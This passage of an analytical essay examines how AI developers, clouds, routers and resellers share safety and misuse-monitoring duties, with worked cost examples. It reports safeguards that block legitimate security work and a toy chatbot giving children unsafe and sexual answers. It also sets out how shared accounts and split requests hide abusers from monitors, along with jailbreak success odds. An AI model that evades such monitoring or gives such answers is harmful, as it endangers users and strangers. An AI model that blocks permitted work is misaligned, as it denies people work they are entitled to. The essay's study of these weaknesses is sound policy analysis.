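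Garcia agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google before any jury heard the case. A court filing of 7 January 2026 disclosed the agreement, and the defendants also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The Florida court dismissed the lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The parties didn't publish the terms (The Sun Daily, *Google and Character.AI settle lawsuits over teen suicide linked to AI chatbot*, 2026), so we don't know how much each defendant paid.

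The case is therefore weak evidence about an ordinary developer's liability. The component ruling is one trial court's view of untested allegations, and few developers have a history like Google's with the firms they supply. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes Character.AI as developed at Google, spun out and later partly brought back. Still, the lawsuit shows that a supplier can face more than a year of litigation and a settlement over an app it says it had no part in making. That prospect may affect how suppliers behave even if no court rules against them.

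### The European Union's rules

The EU has settled by legislation some questions that American courts are still working out. De Chiara and colleagues note that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software and AI systems as products and makes their producers strictly liable, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The EU withdrew a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault for a broader range of harm.

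The revised directive, adopted in 2024, gave member states until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products that reach the market after that date, while the 1985 rules still apply to earlier ones, so court rulings under the new rules are probably years away.

Under the directive, the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. If a model counts as a component, a European patient could claim from its developer as well as from the wrapper firm, which would help if the wrapper firm had no money. The directive also stops companies from using contracts to escape liability to the injured person. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses, so the pensioner cheated out of her savings would need to rely on another law.

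## What can a developer not see or enforce through an intermediary?

A developer that might have to pay for harm done through someone else's product has a reason to look for people who misuse its model. But when those people reach the model through an intermediary, the developer may see only the intermediary's account. Even if the developer can read every request, it may not be able to tell which ones came from the same person.

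### One account, many people

Suppose a wrapper product has 1,000 users who each send 100 requests a month. The developer's filter flags half of all harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. One of the users is a scammer, and 50 of his requests are harmful.

If the developer could see each user separately, the scammer would have about 25 flags and a typical honest user would have one. A rule to investigate anyone with ten or more flags would almost always catch him. The chance that it would flag a particular honest user for investigation in a given month would be less than one in ten million.

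If all 1,000 users share one account, the developer sees 100,000 requests and about 1,025 flags, compared with about 1,000 if the scammer were honest. The number of mistaken flags varies by about 30 from month to month by chance, so the 25 extra flags don't stand out. The filter is still just as accurate, but it no longer helps the developer find the scammer.

The developer can still refuse a request that is plainly dangerous on its own, whoever sent it, and can search for similar wording across requests. It has much more difficulty catching someone who splits a scam into harmless-looking requests, such as one for a polite letter from a bank on Monday and one for a phone script on Thursday.

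Blocking the scammer is also more expensive if the developer can block only the whole account. Suppose each user brings in $100 a year, the model costs 15 cents per dollar of revenue to run, and the scammer costs the developer $2,000 a year in complaints and damage to its reputation. The developer loses $85 a year by blocking him alone. If it blocks the whole account, it loses $85,000 and cuts off 999 honest people, so at least 43 of the 1,000 users would have to be such scammers for blocking to pay off. A channel fee makes blocking slightly cheaper because the developer keeps less of the revenue to begin with. With a 16% fee, it would lose $69,000, so 35 scammers would be enough.

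The developer or the cloud provider can instead ask the customer to find the user responsible, as AWS does when it emails a Bedrock customer about a suspected breach. This works only if the customer keeps good records of its users and is willing to act against one of them.

### Who checks, stores and blocks

The next table compares three ways a business can buy access to a model. The cloud column describes Claude on Bedrock. Anthropic runs Claude Platform on AWS itself and can see much more there.

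| | Direct account | Cloud marketplace (Bedrock) | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the customer's identity | Developer | Mainly AWS, which holds the account | Router |
| Who may hold the prompts | Developer | AWS, which says it doesn't share them with Anthropic | Router and any firm that handles the request after it |
| Who looks for abuse | Developer | AWS, using automated checks | Router and the firm that runs the model |
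| Who can suspend access | Developer, for the account or for one identified user | AWS, for the business customer | Router, for its customer; the model's supplier, for one identity or a whole account |

Anthropic said in its 2026 prospectus that customer verification varies by access channel, which may limit its ability to keep malicious actors from using its models, according to NDTV Profit. The warning doesn't establish that cloud customers face weaker checks than direct customers.

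In the same filing, Anthropic said that in September 2025 it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its own coding tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 targets. The group succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic would probably have found it harder to connect the group's requests if they had been mixed with those of a thousand other users in one customer's account.

By July 2026, Anthropic had also introduced ID checks. The Information reported that the co-founder of a Beijing startup lost access to Claude Code soon after Anthropic announced them, though he didn't know whether the checks were the reason. He started using OpenAI's coding tool that weekend. OpenAI also bars customers in China, but it didn't require ID. The case illustrates how a developer can lose a sale without keeping the user away from frontier models, though one anecdote isn't enough to estimate how many customers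 strict checks drive away.

An ID check on a business account shows who signed the contract, but the person using the model could be any of 40,000 employees. *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, from Weiss Ratings' investment newsletter, makes this point about the order to block foreign nationals, which led Anthropic to turn off its top models for everyone. Anthropic said it couldn't filter users by nationality in real time. Three cloud providers were selling one of those models, Fable, and they shared responsibility for checking customers. But Anthropic couldn't filter its direct users by nationality either, so intermediaries were only part of the problem.

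Rules about who owns a customer are also hard to enforce. Anthropic said in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that firms from places where it doesn't sell, such as China, were still getting access through subsidiaries in other countries. It responded by barring any company with majority Chinese ownership, wherever it was based.

Anthropic expected its rule against Chinese-controlled firms to cost it revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*. If that meant $200–300 million a year, it was roughly 4–7% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. When it announced the rule, Anthropic hadn't explained how it would apply to firms that buy through cloud resellers. To enforce Anthropic's rule, a reseller would have to find out who owned each customer and give up its fees from those the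 rule excluded.

### A code for each user

OpenAI asks business customers to label each request with a "safety identifier", a code that stands for one end user. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, these codes help the company find the source of high-risk requests and block one person instead of the customer's whole organisation.

The customer can make the code by hashing a username or email address, which scrambles it in a way that is hard to reverse but always gives the same result. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends sending a code for the current session.

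With these codes, the developer in the earlier example would see about 25 flags under one user and could block him at a cost of $85. It wouldn't know his name, but the wrapper firm could match the code to his account. OpenAI lets customers send warnings about an identifier directly to their own investigators or support staff.

Routers can pass these codes along. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how customers of Vercel's router can send them to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* warns that if a customer doesn't send any, all its users share one identity, so a block triggered by one user can affect the whole account.

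Identifiers don't fully replace a direct relationship with the user. Someone who signs up again with a new email address gets a new identifier and a clean record, and a visitor who hasn't logged in may get a new identifier every session. Two apps may give the same person different identifiers. The developer also has to trust the wrapper firm, which could hide misuse by attaching a new identifier to every request.

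OpenAI recommends user identifiers but doesn't require them. Suppose they would cost a wrapper firm $5,000 in programmers' time, and a suspension would cost it $100,000. If there is a 1% chance each year that one user's misuse gets the firm suspended, identifiers save it about $1,000 a year on average and take five years to pay for themselves. If the chance is 10%, they save about $10,000 in the first year. The firm's reason to send identifiers therefore depends on how willing the developer is to block whole accounts. The threat of a block is less credible if the developer is reluctant to lose an $85,000 customer.

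Some customers may once have paid more because they sent user codes. Developers often charge less for a request that begins with the same text as an earlier one, because their servers can reuse some of the work. *Prompt Cache Routing + the `user` Parameter*, a programmer's post on OpenAI's developer forum, argued that an app could lose this discount by sending OpenAI's older user code, and that the code never seemed to matter for safety. OpenAI has since separated user tracking from the system that handles the discount, so sending a code should no longer affect the price.

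OpenAI's instructions are also inconsistent. *Safety checks* lists OpenAI's image service among those that accept the new identifier, but *Build with child safety in mind* tells customers who call that service directly to use the older "user" field. This is a small obstacle, but the second page is about preventing the sexual exploitation of children, where tracing an image to a user is especially important.

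### Two million decoy prompts

Firms in the chain can also lose track of where requests go. HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, tested this by sending about two million prompts to AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained a decoy that appeared nowhere else, such as a web link, a password or a key to an empty AWS account. If anyone opened the link or tried the password or key, his team knew that someone had read that prompt.

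*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported that attackers broke into three firms that host AI models. According to *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026), none of the firms knew until Dragos told them, and the earliest break-in dated from mid-July. In the largest case, the attackers stole around 200 AWS keys, tried some within hours and then used them for tens of thousands of requests. The same systems were handling real customers' prompts, which the attackers almost certainly copied as well.

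Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that resellers on one marketplace could read and keep customers' prompts without a break-in, using the marketplace's ordinary logging tools. Some prompts sent to American hosts went on to Chinese AI organisations, and one decoy link appeared in a company's internal chat in China.

Some leaked prompts were sent with a "zero data retention" setting, which is supposed to stop a provider from storing them. Moore concluded that such a setting "only binds the first hop", so a customer can't assume that the next firm in the chain will follow it.

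OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, the addresses where providers offer models. It withdrew some of the labels only as a precaution, and it said that nobody had breached its own systems.

ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names the removed providers as Together AI, Phala and Novita. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* cautions that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named them, although all three firms have disclosed incidents. ENTER.CO summarises what each firm said:

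- **Together AI:** An AI coding agent exposed a login credential, which let an outsider download stored samples of prompts from June and July.
- **Phala:** An attacker took over a server that was handling requests from OpenRouter.
- **Novita:** A routing mistake sent some requests to the Chinese developer MiniMax between 28 May and 11 November.

Novita described a mistake, not a break-in, so these may not be the same three firms that Moore found attackers had entered.

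These disclosures suggest that a company can be wrong for months about where its requests go. They aren't evidence that prompts to Claude or GPT leaked from a major cloud, because the models named came from Chinese developers, including MiniMax, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. The requests that Novita misrouted presumably looked to MiniMax as if they came from Novita, no matter who had written them.

Moore's team also mapped about 2,000 routes that prompts took, and hundreds passed through a system the team couldn't identify, according to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*. Routers can have the same difficulty. Tangle, a small router, says in *Zero Data Retention (ZDR)* that some of the operators it uses self-report which provider is behind them. Tangle can't check these claims, so it excludes those operators from zero-retention requests.

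A developer could use decoys to find out whether a reseller passes its customers' prompts to other firms, but decoys can't identify the people who send the prompts. OpenRouter is already adapting Moore's method to check its own providers.

### Privacy makes monitoring harder

Even when zero retention works as promised, it makes abuse harder to detect. A provider can still screen each prompt as it arrives, but it can't compare the text with what the same user wrote last month. As a partial solution, the provider could delete the prompts and keep only the number of flags for each identifier. That would be enough to apply the ten-flag rule, but an investigator couldn't check whether the flags were mistakes.

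Storing prompts creates risks, as the theft from Together AI shows. According to the Russian news report *Исследователь купил 6 ТБ данных Anthropic Claude с китайского LLM-маршрутизатора* (2026), the researcher Chaofan Shou examined about six terabytes of session data from a Chinese LLM router, some of it from Claude. He found working credentials that could have given access to systems at companies such as Xiaomi and Huawei.

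Data retention may also affect sales. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists data retention issues with Fable among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026. He also blames disappointing models and stronger competition, so we can't tell how much retention mattered.

### Resale without permission

Unauthorised resellers have little reason to help a developer identify their customers. The Hacker News reports that researchers at the security company Okta found more than half a dozen services advertising illegal access to AI models. One charged 5–15% of the official price and had about 880 users, while another had nearly 970.

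At those prices, the million hospital exchanges that cost $5,000 at the official rate would cost $250–750. Anthropic would spend about $750 running the model for them, if its average cost of 15 cents per dollar of revenue applied. Even the highest price would barely cover that, so someone other than the buyer is probably paying for much of the use.

A developer's incentive to monitor resale depends on whether it gets paid for the resold use. When a developer blocks a rule-breaker who pays full price, it loses revenue. If it isn't being paid for the resold use, blocking the reseller saves money and frees computing capacity for paying customers. If another firm bears the loss and the developer still gets paid, the developer has less reason to look for resellers, because blocking them would reduce its revenue. Few of a reseller's customers are likely to replace that revenue by buying directly,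 since they would have to pay about seven to twenty times as much.

A developer may therefore find it worthwhile to catch a reseller but not to investigate one of the reseller's users. Suppose an investigation costs $500 and the user is causing $100 of harm a day. If he is a direct user and blocking him keeps him away for 30 days, the investigation prevents $3,000 of harm. If a reseller can restore his access the next day, blocking the account he used prevents only $100 of harm, which is less than the investigation costs even for a developer that cares about all of the harm.

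The two services with known user numbers had about 1,850 users together, compared with Anthropic's roughly 40 million smaller customers. These figures don't measure the whole trade. The Hacker News also describes a growing Chinese market for services that relay requests to American models, and many people could use a single account on such a service.

A reseller may also advertise a frontier model and secretly supply a cheaper one. If the substitute gives dangerous advice under Claude's name, Anthropic's reputation may suffer, even though safety training for Claude could not have prevented that advice.

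## Which safety features are under-provided?

Channel fees, limited liability and shared accounts don't weaken every safety feature equally. Three questions help to predict which ones will get too little investment:

1. Does the paying customer notice the feature?
2. Does the harm it prevents fall on that customer or on other people?
3. Can a downstream firm supply it if the developer doesn't?

Firms are most likely to neglect a safety feature that customers can't detect, that protects only third parties, and that downstream firms can't supply. Customers won't pay more for a feature if they can't tell whether it exists, and even if they can tell, they may not pay more for one that protects only third parties. The developer then earns almost nothing from the feature, so nobody provides it if downstream firms can't.

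Suppose a feature would cost a developer $200,000 and prevent $1 million of harm, including $60,000 to each of ten downstream firms. If five of the firms recognise the feature and each pays the extra $60,000 it is worth to them, they pay $300,000 in total. A 16% channel fee leaves the developer $252,000, so it builds the feature. A 35% fee leaves only $195,000, so it doesn't. If each firm could add the same protection itself for $30,000, all ten would do so, at a total cost of $300,000.

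Now suppose each firm bears only $10,000 of the harm and strangers bear the other $900,000. The five firms would pay at most $50,000 for the feature, so the developer wouldn't build it even if it sold directly. The firms wouldn't build it either, since each would spend $30,000 to save $10,000. An intermediary's fee can therefore affect whether the developer builds a feature that customers value, but it matters much less for one that protects strangers, which a direct seller would probably neglect too.

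### FoloToy's teddy bear

A parent buys a talking toy and a child uses it, and the developer of the model may know nothing about either of them. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four such toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report for the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund. They fully tested three, because the fourth couldn't stay connected to the internet. One of the three, a $99 teddy bear called Kumma from the Singapore company FoloToy, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless the owner chose another model on a web page.

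With GPT-4o, Kumma told the testers where to find knives, pills and matches, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult. Early in a conversation, it tended to give a little information about sex or drugs and then change the subject. In conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour, it discussed sex explicitly and introduced sexual scenarios that the testers hadn't mentioned. The testers had raised the subject themselves, at times persistently, and acknowledged that a child was unlikely to ask the same questions.

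OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) includes details about lighting matches among the answers that preceded OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy. But according to the testers' own report, FoloToy's Kumma was running a model from another developer, Mistral, when it gave step-by-step instructions for lighting them.

The bear gave unsuitable answers with models from two developers, so FoloToy's own safeguards were probably weak. The other two toys deflected most of the dangerous questions. Curio, which makes one of them, lists OpenAI among the firms that may receive a child's data, so it may have built better protection on a similar model. Curio also told parents in its app that its toys don't discuss adult themes, whereas FoloToy didn't claim on its website to have strong safeguards. A careful parent could have noticed that difference, but couldn't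 easily have checked whether Curio's promise was true.

Some protections also make a toy less fun. Miko 3, a small robot, usually forgot what a user had just told it. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so a short memory makes them less likely to fail. But the testers thought the short memory might also make the robot less engaging. A family would probably notice the dull conversation long before the protection.

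OpenAI's rules already required firms using its models to keep minors safe. The company told the testers that it provides some tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations, but they couldn't tell whether toy makers had to use the tools. OpenAI suspended FoloToy only after these outsiders had bought the toy and published its answers. The suspension came a day after their report, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (Harding, 2025). FoloToy then withdrew all its products for a safety audit, as Futurism's *Not Playing Around* reports.

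Kumma was back on sale by 28 November, two weeks after the suspension, according to an AFP story in Malay Mail (2025). FoloToy said it had spent a week on review and testing, and had improved its content moderation, child-safety systems and cloud safeguards. Its website now said the bear's AI was Coze, a chatbot service owned by ByteDance, according to Must Share News' *S’pore firm’s AI teddy back on shelves after suspension for giving advice*. Yet Futurism found that FoloToy's page for choosing a model offered two versions of GPT-5.1, then OpenAI's latest model.

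In December, PIRG reported that Kumma no longer taught children how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks, according to Harding. A downstream firm can evidently fix such faults within weeks. But FoloToy had strengthened its filters and apparently changed the model at about the same time, so we can't tell which change fixed the faults. They had also brought the company terrible publicity, which gave it a strong reason to fix them before any others.

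PIRG later tested how easily a toy maker could get access to a model. Its team signed up with five developers, as Landymore describes in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how the team would use its models and whether the product was for minors. The team then built a chatbot that imitated a teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each time.

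FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1 at that point, while OpenAI said the company's access remained revoked. FoloToy's claim may have been false, or the company may have opened an account under another name. It could also have bought access from a router or a reseller, in which case OpenAI might have seen only the intermediary's account.

Safeguards from other toy makers also fail. Common Sense Media (2026) tested three AI toys and judged 27% of their outputs inappropriate for children, although all three had guardrails. When a tester posing as a child asked Miko 3 for a good place to jump from, the robot made suggestions while telling the child to be safe, according to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026). Testers look for weak spots, so an ordinary child would probably hear unsuitable answers less often. But Miko 3 had done fairly well in PIRG's tests two months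 earlier, so one good result is weak evidence that a toy is safe.

### The same model in an app and through an API

Other firms' software uses a model through its API, which lets one program use another. If developers take the most care where they deal with users directly, a model should behave better in its developer's own app than through the API.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) offers some support for this. It compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in ChatGPT and through the API, tracking eight behaviours as conversations went on. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, where it referred users to help 40 times as often. We would expect this result if OpenAI had put safeguards into its own app and left API customers to add theirs. But with GPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the app had more negative behaviour. The ratio of 40 could also reflect a fairly small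 absolute difference if GPT-4o almost never referred anyone to help through the API.

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used two standard sets of questions, with and without web search. BBQ tests for social bias, and SafetyBench covers a wider range of safety problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | App, no search | API, no search | App, with search | API, with search |
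|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 79.1% | 81.9% | 75.9% | 77.8% |
| SafetyBench | 85.9% | 88.5% | 84.4% | 80.6% |

The API did better in three of the four comparisons. Without search, the app's and API's SafetyBench accuracy differed by only 2.6 points. The paper describes the app's answers in this comparison as roughly half as likely to be correct, which confuses odds with probability. Turning on search lowered the API's SafetyBench score by 7.9 points and the app's by 1.5. A downstream firm's decision to add web search could therefore affect safety more than its choice between an app and an API.

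*Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to seven models and got less hostile answers through the API than through the apps. This surprised the researchers, because one might expect the apps to have stronger safety restrictions. However, a questionnaire score is weak evidence of how a model would treat a distressed user.

Tests of general ability show similar differences. Across nine benchmarks, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found that accuracy was 3.4% lower on average in the chat interface than through the API. On one benchmark, the gap for GPT 5.4 Thinking was 19%. The seven systems also ranked differently, with a correlation of only 0.52 between their API and app rankings (1 would mean an identical order). Safety tests may have the same problem, so a hospital that builds on an API shouldn't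 rely on tests of the public app.

The four studies don't show a consistent safety advantage for developers' own apps. Even a consistent gap wouldn't prove that developers neglect API customers, because many businesses want a plain model that they can instruct and filter themselves. The studies also compare apps with APIs, not one distributor with another, so they don't measure whether Claude is safer on Bedrock, through a router or directly from Anthropic.

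### Paying for one model and getting another

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that 187 academic papers had used 17 unofficial resellers, which it calls "shadow APIs". It audited three of them, comparing their usefulness, safety and model identity with the official versions. Behaviour often differed. Output patterns at some of the addresses tested also suggested that the reseller was supplying a different model from the one it advertised.

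These patterns don't prove fraud, and the audit covered only three services, too few to estimate how common substitution is. A reseller could also alter a genuine model's behaviour by changing its instructions or settings. Either way, a customer who chose a model for its safety record may not get the behaviour that record was based on.

Substitution also deprives the developer of the reward for its safety work. Suppose a customer pays a reseller $50 to use a frontier model that the developer sells for $100, and the reseller secretly supplies a different model that costs the reseller $10. The reseller keeps $40, and the developer whose reputation attracted the customer gets nothing.

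It can be just as hard to tell which model a consumer product uses. The Chinese toy maker Alilo advertised a toy rabbit as running on GPT-4o mini, but OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from its domain, according to Harding. Alilo may have used another model or bought access to OpenAI's through an intermediary. PIRG also found claims that at least five toys used Google's Gemini, although Google forbids developers from using it in products for minors, as Landymore reports. A parent would struggle to verify these claims by talking to the toys.

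### Seven features compared

Developers generally don't publish what they spend on each safety feature, so we can't test the predictions below against their budgets. The last column instead gives evidence about what firms did or how well their safeguards worked. A "shortfall" means less protection than would be worth paying for if all the harm were counted.

| Feature | Does the customer notice it? | Who bears the harm? | Can a downstream firm supply it? | Prediction | Evidence |
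|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of unqualified advice | Sometimes, by testing | Users and the downstream firm | Yes | Small shortfall, because firms can top up | Tsoy's model supports this; comparisons of apps and APIs are mixed |
| Protection against misuse that harms third parties | Mainly when it blocks a legitimate request | Third parties | Partly, with filters | Large shortfall | Some against: Anthropic gave up revenue to exclude Chinese-controlled firms |
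| Age and crisis safeguards | Rarely, until they fail | Children and distressed users | Yes | Large differences between downstream firms | For: the toys tested by Murray and colleagues varied widely |
| Detection of misuse across customers | No | Mostly third parties | No | Largest shortfall | Indirect support: four of five developers barely vetted PIRG's team |
| Safety after fine-tuning | Rarely | Users and third parties | Largely, by retesting and retraining | Shortfall where firms don't retest | For: experiments show that safeguards can weaken, but not how often this happens in products |
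| Documentation for downstream firms | Yes | The downstream firm, then its users | No, though it can run its own tests | Good instructions, less about weaknesses | Anecdotal support: OpenAI gave conflicting instructions on user codes |
| Return of incident reports to the developer | No | Mostly users of other products | Yes, but it has little reason to | Large shortfall | Some support: a consumer group, not FoloToy, exposed Kumma's faults |

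Tsoy lists refusing to give unqualified advice and refusing to help with misconduct among the behaviours that more training data can improve. The training may cost about the same for both, but firms have much less reason to pay for the second. A travel agency, for example, loses customers over bad advice but loses little if a stranger uses its chatbot to write a scam.

The ten travel agencies from the earlier example give a rough sense of the size of this difference. With subscription fees, their final safety level against bad advice was 10. Suppose scams caused as much harm as bad advice, but the agencies bore only 1% of it. Their target for safety against scams would then fall to 1, the level the model provides without extra training. The developer would still do a little training, and by Tsoy's formulas the final level against scams would be about 1.4.

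Developers sometimes protect strangers even when their customers won't pay for it. Anthropic lost revenue by barring Chinese-controlled firms, although most of its customers had no obvious reason to pay more for that. Governments, future regulation and the beliefs of a company's leaders can all give a developer reasons to protect strangers that the three questions leave out. Those reasons may be stronger for catastrophic risks than for everyday scams.

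Detecting misuse that is spread across customers fails all three tests. Suppose a scammer splits his work among three apps. Each app's owner sees a request that looks harmless, and only a firm that sees all three requests could connect them. The developer is the obvious candidate, but intermediaries may hide who is behind each request. None of the three owners would pay much for the detection either, because the scam's victim is a third party.

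PIRG's sign-up test is only indirect evidence that developers neglect this work, because a developer might ask new customers few questions and still monitor what they do afterwards. OpenAI told PIRG that it runs classifiers, programs that sort text automatically, to help stop people from using its services to harm minors. But if FoloToy did return under another name, OpenAI failed to recognise a customer it had already suspended.

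After fine-tuning, a firm is more likely to check whether a model has learned its new task than whether its old safeguards still work. A clinic that trains a model on appointment notes will test whether it books patients correctly, but may not test whether it still refuses to recommend a dangerous dose. Such safeguards can weaken even when the training data is harmless, according to experiments described by Williams and colleagues.

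It would often be cheaper for the developer to check whether firms' safeguards have weakened than for each firm to check its own. Suppose a good set of safety tests costs $50,000 to build and $100 each time it is run. If 1,000 firms each built their own, they would spend about $50 million. If the developer built one set and ran it for all of them, the total would be $150,000. But firms that don't know their safeguards may have weakened won't ask for this service, so the developer may see little demand for it.

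Documentation is better provided because programmers need it before they can use a model, and a developer that explains its product badly will lose sales. But a frank list of weaknesses can put buyers off, and good safety guidance may also help a rival's customers. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) turned OpenAI's principles for users under 18 into instructions and tested 18 chatbot APIs with and without them. The instructions told each chatbot to put a teenager's safety first and encourage support from trusted people. They also stated that the user was between 13 and 17, which a toy maker may know but the maker of a general-purpose app often doesn't.

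Incident reports have the opposite problem, because the downstream firm has the information and the developer needs it. Suppose a toy maker discovers that a model becomes unsafe in long conversations. Reporting this would cost the toy maker $1,000 in staff time and save 30 other toy makers $500 each, or $15,000 in total. But the toy maker that reported it would receive none of those savings and might lose its access to the model. If the same fault appeared in the developer's own app, users could complain to the developer directly.

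The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), written for the state legislature, finds a lack of incident reporting and independent safety testing for commercial chatbots. This fits the prediction, although it concerns incident reporting in general, not only reports from downstream firms to developers. Without a reliable count of incidents, we can't calculate how many are never reported to the developer.

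## What can a developer do about the products built on its model?

A developer decides who may use its model, on what terms and with which abilities, although it can't add an age check to another firm's sign-up page.

| Tool | Main cost to the developer | Whom it protects best | Is it in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy that customers must pass on | Little to write, much more to enforce | Users of products whose makers obey it | Yes, though FoloToy broke OpenAI's rule on minors |
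| Free safety tools and instructions | Building and updating them | Users of firms too small to build their own | OpenAI offers some, but it may not require toy makers to use them |
| Vetting before access | Staff time and lost sign-ups | Third parties | For cybersecurity work, but four of five developers barely vetted PIRG's team |
| Suspension | The account's revenue | Users and third parties, until the firm finds another supplier | Yes, as with FoloToy |
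| Limits on what a model will do | Sales to legitimate specialists | Third parties | Yes, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |

### Rules, tools and suspensions

When a downstream firm accepts a developer's usage policy, it has to hold its own users to the same rules. On Bedrock, for example, a hospital is responsible for what its patients type. The policy costs little to write, and it gives the developer a contractual right to suspend anyone who breaks it. But a firm that cares only about profit will obey the rules only if breaking them would cost it more than following them.

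If an age check costs the wrapper firm $100,000 a year and a suspension would cost it $500,000, the check pays for itself only when the yearly chance of suspension is above 20%. To catch violators that often, someone has to test the products. Testing needn't be expensive. FoloToy's bear cost $99, and its safeguards failed within an hour of conversation. A developer could run many such tests if it knew which products used its model.

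Large partners get more attention than a small toy maker, which gets the standard terms. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the company typically signs custom contracts with large partners, partly to make sure that the partner's product "provides for safety at scale".

A developer can also make safety cheaper for downstream firms by giving them a filter or tested instructions. Suppose a free tool halved the cost of each travel agency's own safety work in the ten-agency example. By Tsoy's formulas, each agency's target would rise from 10 to about 14, while its combined spending on accidents and top-ups would fall from $175,000 to about $135,000. With subscription fees and equal bargaining power, the developer would recover half of that saving, about $200,000 across all ten agencies. It would also cut its own extra training from 6.25 units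 to about 1.6, because that training would now save the agencies less.

The developer can recover this money only if the tool works best with its own model. If the tool worked equally well with a rival's model, agencies would save the same amount wherever they bought, so the developer couldn't charge more for its model. A free tool also does little for scam victims unless agencies have a reason to switch it on.

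Suspending a customer gives the rules some force, but the developer loses that customer's revenue. The developer can also learn from the misuse that led to the suspension. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, banned and reported the accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. The number of accounts a developer bans is a poor measure of protection, however, because someone who opens three replacement accounts and loses each of them adds three to the total without necessarily doing less harm.

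### Checking customers before they get access

OpenAI and Anthropic both vet some customers in advance for cybersecurity work, where a defender and an attacker may ask for the same thing.

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two levels of OpenAI's Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models without the usual filters on cyber requests. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained specially for security research. OpenAI verifies applicants' identities, requires legal attestations and monitors what they do. Since September 2026, it has also required individual members to log in with a physical security key.

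OpenAI tested how often its models would help with advanced attack techniques, such as combining several flaws into one working attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of the requests with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. OpenAI wrote and ran this test itself. The test covers only the riskiest requests, so Blue may still be useful for everyday defensive work such as reviewing code.

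Honest customers bear part of the burden of vetting. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in his own product. It found a flaw that he could fix by changing one line, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He complains that to get an exemption he would have to wait several business days, send Anthropic his ID and give up any exemption from data retention, and that Anthropic might still say no.

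Vetting is likely to put off people who need access only occasionally, as one angry blog post illustrates, though a single post doesn't show how many people have this problem. A security consultancy can apply once and benefit for years, while an engineer with an occasional question may not bother to apply.

### The limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

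Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the general version of the model will review code and fix flaws but refuses to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a working demonstration of how to attack a flaw. OpenAI gave the advanced abilities to a small group of testers first and planned to extend them to Daybreak Blue.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules), and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Even at Astra's rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The true chance may be lower because real attempts often resemble one another, but an attacker who keeps trying may still succeed, so it matters whether anyone notices the failed attempts.

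OpenAI monitors high-risk users across several conversations and makes Astra refuse more of their requests. This extra protection is weaker when many people share one account without user identifiers. But Astra's refusal training also covers customers of Azure and Bedrock, through which OpenAI planned to sell the model.

OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It also annoyed paying subscribers by giving Astra to Daybreak organisations first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised within hours for the "messy rollout", according to TechRadar.

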